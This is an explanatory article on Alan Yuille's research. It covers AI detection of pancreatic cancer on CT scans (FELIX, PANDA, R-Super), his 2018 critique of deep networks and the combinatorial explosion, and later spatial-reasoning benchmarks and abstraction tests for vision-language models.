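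The network learns from masks, which are outlines that people draw around organs and tumours in every slice of a scan. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Algorithm Aims for Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* (2019) describes four researchers colour-coding organs on screen for this purpose. A radiologist can take 30 minutes to draw one three-dimensional tumour mask. The Johns Hopkins collection eventually included 3,488 scans with masks of pancreatic tumours. According to Bassi and colleagues, building it took eight radiologists five years and cost millions of dollars.

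A network that outlines tumours can also detect them, since a scan in which it marks a tumour counts as positive. The outline also shows a radiologist where to look, so it is easier to check than a bare "yes". A test's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. *The FELIX Project* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reported a sensitivity above 95% for ductal adenocarcinoma, at a specificity above 95% in patients without pancreatic disease. The Lustgarten Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Find Pancreatic Cancer Earlier* gives lower figures for tumours of average size, with sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 85%.

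### PANDA

Most scans for pancreatic cancer use contrast, a dye that makes tumours easier to see. Doctors order scans without contrast for many other reasons, such as checking the lungs, but radiologists had long thought it impossible to identify pancreatic cancer on these scans. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023), Cao, Xia and colleagues trained a system called PANDA to detect it. Yuille co-wrote the paper with researchers from the Chinese company Alibaba and from hospitals in China and the Czech Republic.

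PANDA's training data came from 3,208 patients at one Shanghai hospital. Radiologists outlined the tumours on contrast scans, and software transferred the outlines to non-contrast scans of the same patients. PANDA therefore learned from outlines that were hard to see in the scans it was given. One network locates the pancreas, a second detects abnormal tissue, and a third classifies any abnormality as ductal adenocarcinoma or one of seven other types. The team tuned the second network for a specificity of 99% to limit false alarms.

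Cao and colleagues compared PANDA with 33 radiologists on non-contrast scans of 291 patients, 108 of whom had ductal adenocarcinoma. PANDA's sensitivity for that cancer was 92.6%, 34.1 percentage points above the radiologists' average, and its specificity was 97.3%, 6.3 points above their average. But radiologists do not normally diagnose this cancer without contrast. In a harder comparison, 15 pancreatic specialists read contrast scans of the same patients, while PANDA still used the non-contrast scans. PANDA's sensitivity was 13 points higher than the specialists', and its specificity was about the same. The readers knew only each patient's age and sex, whereas a radiologist in practice would also know the symptoms and medical history.

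Among 5,337 patients at nine other centres, PANDA identified ductal adenocarcinoma with a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 95.7%. On chest scans, which often cut off part of the pancreas, it used indirect signs such as a widened pancreatic duct to flag 75% of the patients whose cancer lay entirely outside the image.

A large share of the patients in these tests had a tumour, which is not true of ordinary hospital patients. The team therefore ran the system on past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, in two groups. In the first group of 16,420, PANDA identified 42 of the 44 ductal adenocarcinomas and wrongly flagged about 33 other patients as having that cancer. Its sensitivity for abnormalities of any kind was lower, at 84.6%, but most of the ones it missed were benign cysts. The team then retrained the system on its mistakes and tested it on the other 4,110 patients. Specificity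 rose to 99.9%, but this figure excludes false alarms that turned out to be other diseases in or near the pancreas.

Specificity matters a great deal in screening because the cancer is rare. Cao and colleagues assume 13 cases per 100,000 adults. At a specificity of 99.9%, screening 100,000 adults would produce about 11 correct detections and 100 false alarms. At 95%, it would detect about as many cancers but produce about 5,000 false alarms.

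### Larger datasets

Progress still depends on labelled scans. For years, the most widely used dataset for outlining the pancreas had only 82 scans, with no tumours marked, according to the review *Deep Learning for Pancreas Segmentation* (2024). PANDA was relatively inaccurate on pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, a rare type that makes up less than 5% of pancreatic cancers. Li, Chen and colleagues have since assembled scans of 469 patients with these tumours (*An Exceptional Dataset For Rare Pancreatic Tumor Segmentation*, 2025).

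Yuille's group has also looked for a substitute for masks. Hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of radiology reports that record the number, size and position of the tumours radiologists see. In R-Super, a method by Bassi and colleagues, a language model first extracts these facts. The segmentation network then trains on scans with masks and scans with only a report. For scans with only a report, it incurs a penalty if the total volume it marks as tumour differs from the volume calculated from the report. A roughly spherical tumour 2 cm across, for instance, has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres. A second, stricter penalty applies if the number, diameters or locations of the tumours do not match the report. Once trained, the network needs only the scan.

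In the largest experiment, Bassi and colleagues added 41,418 scans with reports to the Johns Hopkins collection. Detection and outlining improved even though that collection already had thousands of masks. Across all their experiments, training with reports as well as masks beat training on masks alone by up to 15% on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The team also released 684 scans with reports, 445 of them showing pancreatic tumours. Reports omit any tumour that the radiologist overlooked, so follow-up work also uses reports from patients' later scans.

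### Detection and survival

Most of these results are retrospective, meaning the researchers ran the software on old scans after doctors had made their decisions, and none show that it saves lives. In its first group of ordinary hospital patients, PANDA found 26 abnormalities that doctors had initially missed, eight of which doctors had since found. The researchers invited the remaining patients for another scan, but only one came, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm neuroendocrine tumour from that patient.

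Some evidence suggests that networks can find the cancer before doctors do. The review *Advancements in Radiomics-Based AI for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* reports that another group's network was 84% accurate on scans taken up to three years before diagnosis, but cautions that the choice of patients may have biased this result.

Even correct early detection may not lengthen a patient's life. Cao and colleagues cite a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose cancer was found by screening, against 1.5 years for those diagnosed in other ways. But survival is counted from diagnosis. If a patient would die in 2030 regardless of treatment, finding the cancer in 2026 instead of 2028 raises the recorded survival from two years to four, even though the patient lives no longer. Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours, because they remain detectable for longer before causing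 symptoms. False alarms can also cause harm by leading to further tests and sometimes unnecessary surgery.

Cao and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of the scan, to weigh the benefits against the risks and costs. The most direct evidence would come from a large trial that randomly assigned people to have their scans read with or without the software, then compared pancreatic cancer deaths between the groups.

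## Yuille's public views on the limits of deep networks

In August 2011, a year before deep networks transformed computer vision, Yuille and the MIT researcher Aude Oliva ran the Frontiers in Computer Vision workshop at MIT. They invited 90 people to 14 sessions over three days, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers Push Towards New Frontiers in Computer Vision*. Participants agreed that the field needed better teaching and began a list of 20 techniques that every researcher should learn.

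In *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper with Chenxi Liu of Johns Hopkins, Yuille recalled "enormous disagreement" at the workshop about the potential of deep networks. Yann LeCun, who had developed early convolutional networks, predicted that everybody would eventually use them. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, so well that much of the field's scepticism faded. By 2014 Yuille was using deep networks himself in DeepLab, and *Deep Nets* acknowledges that LeCun was right.

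### Praise and three restrictions

Yuille and Liu first posted the paper in 2018 and later revised it. Its subtitle, "What have they ever done for Vision?", is a Monty Python joke. They wrote that they spent half their time criticising deep networks and the other half defending them, often against people who insisted the networks could never do things they already did. Deep networks almost always outperformed the alternatives, with large gains in detecting objects, finding edges, locating human joints and estimating depth. But Yuille and Liu worried about the influence of fashion on research, since papers on neural networks had once been hard to publish and it now sometimes seemed hard to publish papers on anything else.

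They wrote that most networks could do only the task each was designed for, so a network that classified ImageNet photographs could not find a person's joints. Almost all networks also needed labelled data, which drew researchers towards tasks that were easy to label. Drawing a box around an object, for example, is much quicker than marking joints.

The third restriction was that a network with high benchmark scores could fail badly on other images. In a 2016 experiment, Weichao Qiu and Yuille used a video game engine to show a virtual sofa to a standard object detector from different camera positions. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. With the camera on one side of the sofa, 30 degrees above the horizontal, the detector scored 1.0. When they raised the camera to 60 degrees, the score fell to 0.1. Yuille and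 Liu thought the training photographs had probably been taken mostly from certain viewpoints. The experiment used only one sofa, so it does not show how common such failures were.

Context caused errors too. When Yuille's group pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. Presumably it had learned that people are more likely than monkeys to hold guitars, and that birds are more likely than guitars to appear in a jungle. Other errors came from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. One change, invisible to people, made a network classify a king penguin as a chihuahua. Yuille and Liu conceded that most other vision algorithms would be much easier to fool.

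### The combinatorial argument

Yuille and Liu regarded these failures as early signs of a deeper problem, which they called the combinatorial explosion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The appearance of an object depends on many factors that can vary independently, such as the camera position, the lighting and the object's texture. A simple graphics program for drawing one object might have 13 such parameters.
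2. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000 to the power of 13, or 10³⁹, different images. Adding more objects, which can partly hide one another, increases the number further.
3. No dataset can cover so many images. A person who sees 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ a year, and would need 10³⁰ years to see them all.
4. Deep networks can interpolate between the patterns in their training data, but cannot extrapolate far beyond them.
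5. Larger datasets will therefore not be enough to make deep networks reliable on complex tasks in unrestricted settings. Nor can researchers establish that a network is reliable by testing it on a random sample of images.

They did not think this applied to every task. Medical scans vary much less than street scenes (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum, for instance), so they expected deep networks to do extremely well there. The results of FELIX and PANDA on CT scans fit that prediction.

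The figure of 10³⁹ exaggerates the difficulty. With 1,000 camera positions spread evenly around an object, neighbouring positions are about a third of a degree apart and give almost identical images. With only 10 values for each parameter, the total falls to 10¹³, though a person would still need 10,000 years to see that many images.

A more serious objection is that a learner may not need to see every combination. If it could learn the effect of each parameter separately, it could see every value of every parameter in 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 images and work out the combinations from those. Real factors interact, as when shape and lighting together determine a shadow, so it would need more images than that, but possibly far fewer than 10³⁹. People evidently do something similar, because they recognise objects in combinations they have never seen.

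The argument therefore depends on the claim that deep networks cannot extrapolate far, and the size of the number does little to support that claim. Yuille and Liu had evidence of poor extrapolation in the networks of their day. But they called it "an open issue" whether deep networks could learn features that "factorize" visual properties, or represent each one separately. If networks can do this, a finite dataset could be enough.

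### Models built from parts

Yuille and Liu expected compositional models to be part of the solution. Such a model explicitly represents an object as parts and rules for combining them. For example, letters and digits can form about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ten-character strings, ignoring case. A compositional model can represent them all with only the 36 characters and a rule for placing them.

Their main evidence came from CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters websites use to block bots. In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues showed that a compositional model could read them well after training on relatively little data, while deep networks did much worse. The model represented a letter's shape separately from its appearance, and could "explain away" a missing piece of a letter by inferring that another letter was covering it. However, CAPTCHAs suit this approach unusually well because their parts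 are few and known.

Yuille and Liu admitted that compositional models were hard to learn from data, since a program has to discover both the parts and the rules for combining them. They reported only "limited success", including a 2010 system by Yuille and others that built object shapes from edges without labels. Analysis by synthesis also needed realistic likelihoods, and in 2018 researchers had these for little beyond faces, letters and regular textures.

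Yuille and Liu also wanted to change how vision systems are tested. Researchers normally report a system's average performance, but an average can hide a rare and disastrous error. For example, datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road, they pointed out. They proposed looking for the worst cases, much as engineers look for the weak points of an aircraft. This is fairly easy for systems that judge depth using two cameras, because researchers know that shiny and textureless surfaces cause errors and can vary both with computer graphics. Most tasks have no such short list of hazards, so for these they suggested searching for larger changes that fool the system but not a person, such as covering part of an object.

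### Foundation models

By 2026 Yuille was more optimistic about large datasets. Yuille and Kersten discuss foundation models, which are networks trained on so much varied data that researchers can reuse them for many tasks. They describe three ways of getting enough data:

- A network can learn useful features from unlabelled images. One of their examples is iBOT, a method that Yuille co-wrote.
- A network can propose labels for people to check and correct, and then train on the corrected labels. The segmentation model SAM learned this way.
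- Researchers can generate training images with computer graphics, as for Depth Anything, which estimates depth from a single photograph.

Yuille and Kersten find foundation models "very exciting" because the models suggest that datasets for some tasks can reach a critical size, beyond which the algorithms work on almost all real-world images. In 2018, Yuille and Liu wrote that datasets might never be large enough. Foundation models also loosen the other two restrictions, since they need fewer labels and one network can serve many tasks.

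Yuille and Kersten do not estimate the critical size or list the tasks that have reached it. A system that works on almost all images can still fail too often. If a car's camera takes 30 images a second and its software misreads one in a million, the software makes an error about every nine hours of driving. Testing on worst cases is therefore still justified, even though the prediction about datasets now looks too pessimistic for some tasks.

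His view of generated images changed in a similar way. Yuille and Liu had found that generative adversarial networks, an earlier method of producing images, gave disappointing results for analysis by synthesis. Yuille and Kersten write that newer image generators, combined with video-game graphics techniques, may make it practical to model how even very complex images arise.

### Tests of spatial reasoning

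Yuille's group has continued to look for weaknesses, now mainly in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), with Yuille as last author, tests whether these models understand the three-dimensional arrangement of a scene. It has 2,772 questions of 12 types, for example which of two objects is higher, or whether a bottle is to the left or right of a man from his own point of view.

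To prevent lucky or superficial answers, Ma and his co-authors avoided questions that a model could answer from positions in the flat image alone, and balanced the answers by finding pairs of images for which the same question has opposite answers. They also tested mirror images. Each question has two or four options, which are presented in different orders, and a model must choose correctly every time. Random guessing scores 20.9%, while guessing once per question and keeping that answer in every order scores 45.8%.

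People scored 95.7%. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 44.2%, slightly below consistent guessing. The best general-purpose model reached 52.0%. SpatialReasoner, a model from Yuille's group that works out three-dimensional positions and orientations as explicit steps, reached 60.3%.

A separate set of questions used two computer-generated views of the same scene, one from a normal standing position and the other tilted, very high or very low. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51.2% on the normal views to 44.3% on the unusual ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 59.9% to 49.5%. Ma and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few such viewpoints in training and that they lack an explicit three-dimensional representation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two causes. If the main cause is the training data, more varied data might be enough to fix the problem.

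More recent work supports the use of explicit representations. Sun, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning*, built a system called DiSR. Specialised networks estimate each object's position, size and orientation, and a language model then answers from a written list of these measurements without seeing the image. DiSR set a new record on 3DSRBench:

| System | Score on 3DSRBench | Source |
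|---|---|---|
| People | 95.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| DiSR | 67.6% | Sun and colleagues |
| HiSpatial, trained on 2 billion spatial questions | 63.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| SpatialReasoner | 60.3% | Ma and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model that DiSR adapts | 53.7% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | Ma and colleagues |

When Sun and colleagues replaced DiSR's estimates with the correct measurements on CV-Bench-3D, an easier benchmark, DiSR answered every question about depth and distance correctly. Its errors on those questions had therefore come from measuring the scene. The team also found that a crude rule, choosing whichever object is nearer in the flat image, gets 80% of the distance questions on CV-Bench-3D right but only 34% of a similar type on 3DSRBench, so 3DSRBench's precautions against shortcuts evidently worked.

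Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *SCOUT* (2026) reports 53.0% for SpatialReasoner instead of 60.3%. *Enhancing MLLM Spatial Understanding via Active 3D Scene Exploration for Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (2026) reports 65.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also reports 58.4% for an older model, SpatialLLM, for which Ma and colleagues found 44.8%. The proprietary models in Sun and colleagues' comparison, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are old, so the comparison doesn't show how close the best current models come to human performance.

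Other benchmarks test somewhat newer models. *PolyComp* (2026) tests reasoning about shapes made of joined cubes, where guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones.

Izhac, Yoshida and Clark (2026), in *SpaceMCP*, report that GPT-5 scored 41.9% on MMSI-Bench, which asks about several images of the same scene, while people scored 97.2%. They gave another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, an automatically built three-dimensional map that it could query for distances and directions, and its score on the same benchmark rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The map did not help with everything. On another benchmark, the system scored 46.2% at counting objects, while a model trained for spatial reasoning scored 82.1%.

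Models can also improve without an explicit map. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialASM*, trained models to describe in words how a scene would look from another position. The models then answered questions without an external map. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by only 1.2 to 3.5 points, but one model gained 8.7 points on part of Spatial457, another benchmark from Yuille's group. Networks can therefore learn some of this ability from suitable training. The systems with explicit maps also use deep networks to build them, so their success is evidence for combining the two approaches, as Yuille and Liu recommended in 2018.

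### Abstraction

Yuille and Liu also argued that people could reason more abstractly than the deep networks of 2018. They mentioned visual analogies and puzzles from IQ tests, in which the solver infers a pattern from eight pictures and supplies the ninth. They suspected that current techniques would "reach a wall".

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of this kind of ability. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The best models from Google and Anthropic scored about 94% on ARC-AGI-2. The third version uses interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting ARC Prize, reported that month that GPT-6.2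 scored 100% on it with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

Deep networks can now solve abstract puzzles that Yuille and Liu would have expected them to fail, although the 2018 claim was about the networks of its time, which were much smaller and mostly did a single task. The puzzles use simple coloured grids, so they do not test everything the two had in mind. Yuille and Liu also mentioned analogies that depend on an object's parts or purpose, which a system would first have to recognise in a photograph.

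### Responsible AI

Yuille and Kersten say that vision-language models perform "amazingly well" but are black boxes that hallucinate and fail in ways nobody can interpret. They report a wider argument that AI should be controllable, fail in understandable ways and have guaranteed performance. They conjecture that Bayesian methods, though technically harder, will be necessary for this because they allow structured representations and three-dimensional models of objects, agents and their interactions. They also think the Bayesian approach fits human development, since children learn by making predictions about the world and testing them.

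They offer this as a conjecture and do not show that other methods must fail. A Bayesian system can also be confidently wrong if its model of the world is wrong. DiSR gives some support to the claim about structured representations, because its written measurements let researchers trace an error to perception or to reasoning. But the measurements do not prevent errors. Izhac and colleagues note that if their system outlines an object badly, it produces a plausible but wrong box, and the mistake carries into every later calculation without warning.

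Yuille's other published remarks on safety are also about reliability. Yuille and Liu wrote that AI would probably need interpretable models, partly so that engineers could find faults and guarantee safety. Ma and colleagues wrote that the drop in accuracy from unusual viewpoints "raises serious concerns about AI safety", since robots' cameras often record scenes from such viewpoints. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2026 overview discusses human extinction or proposes regulation.
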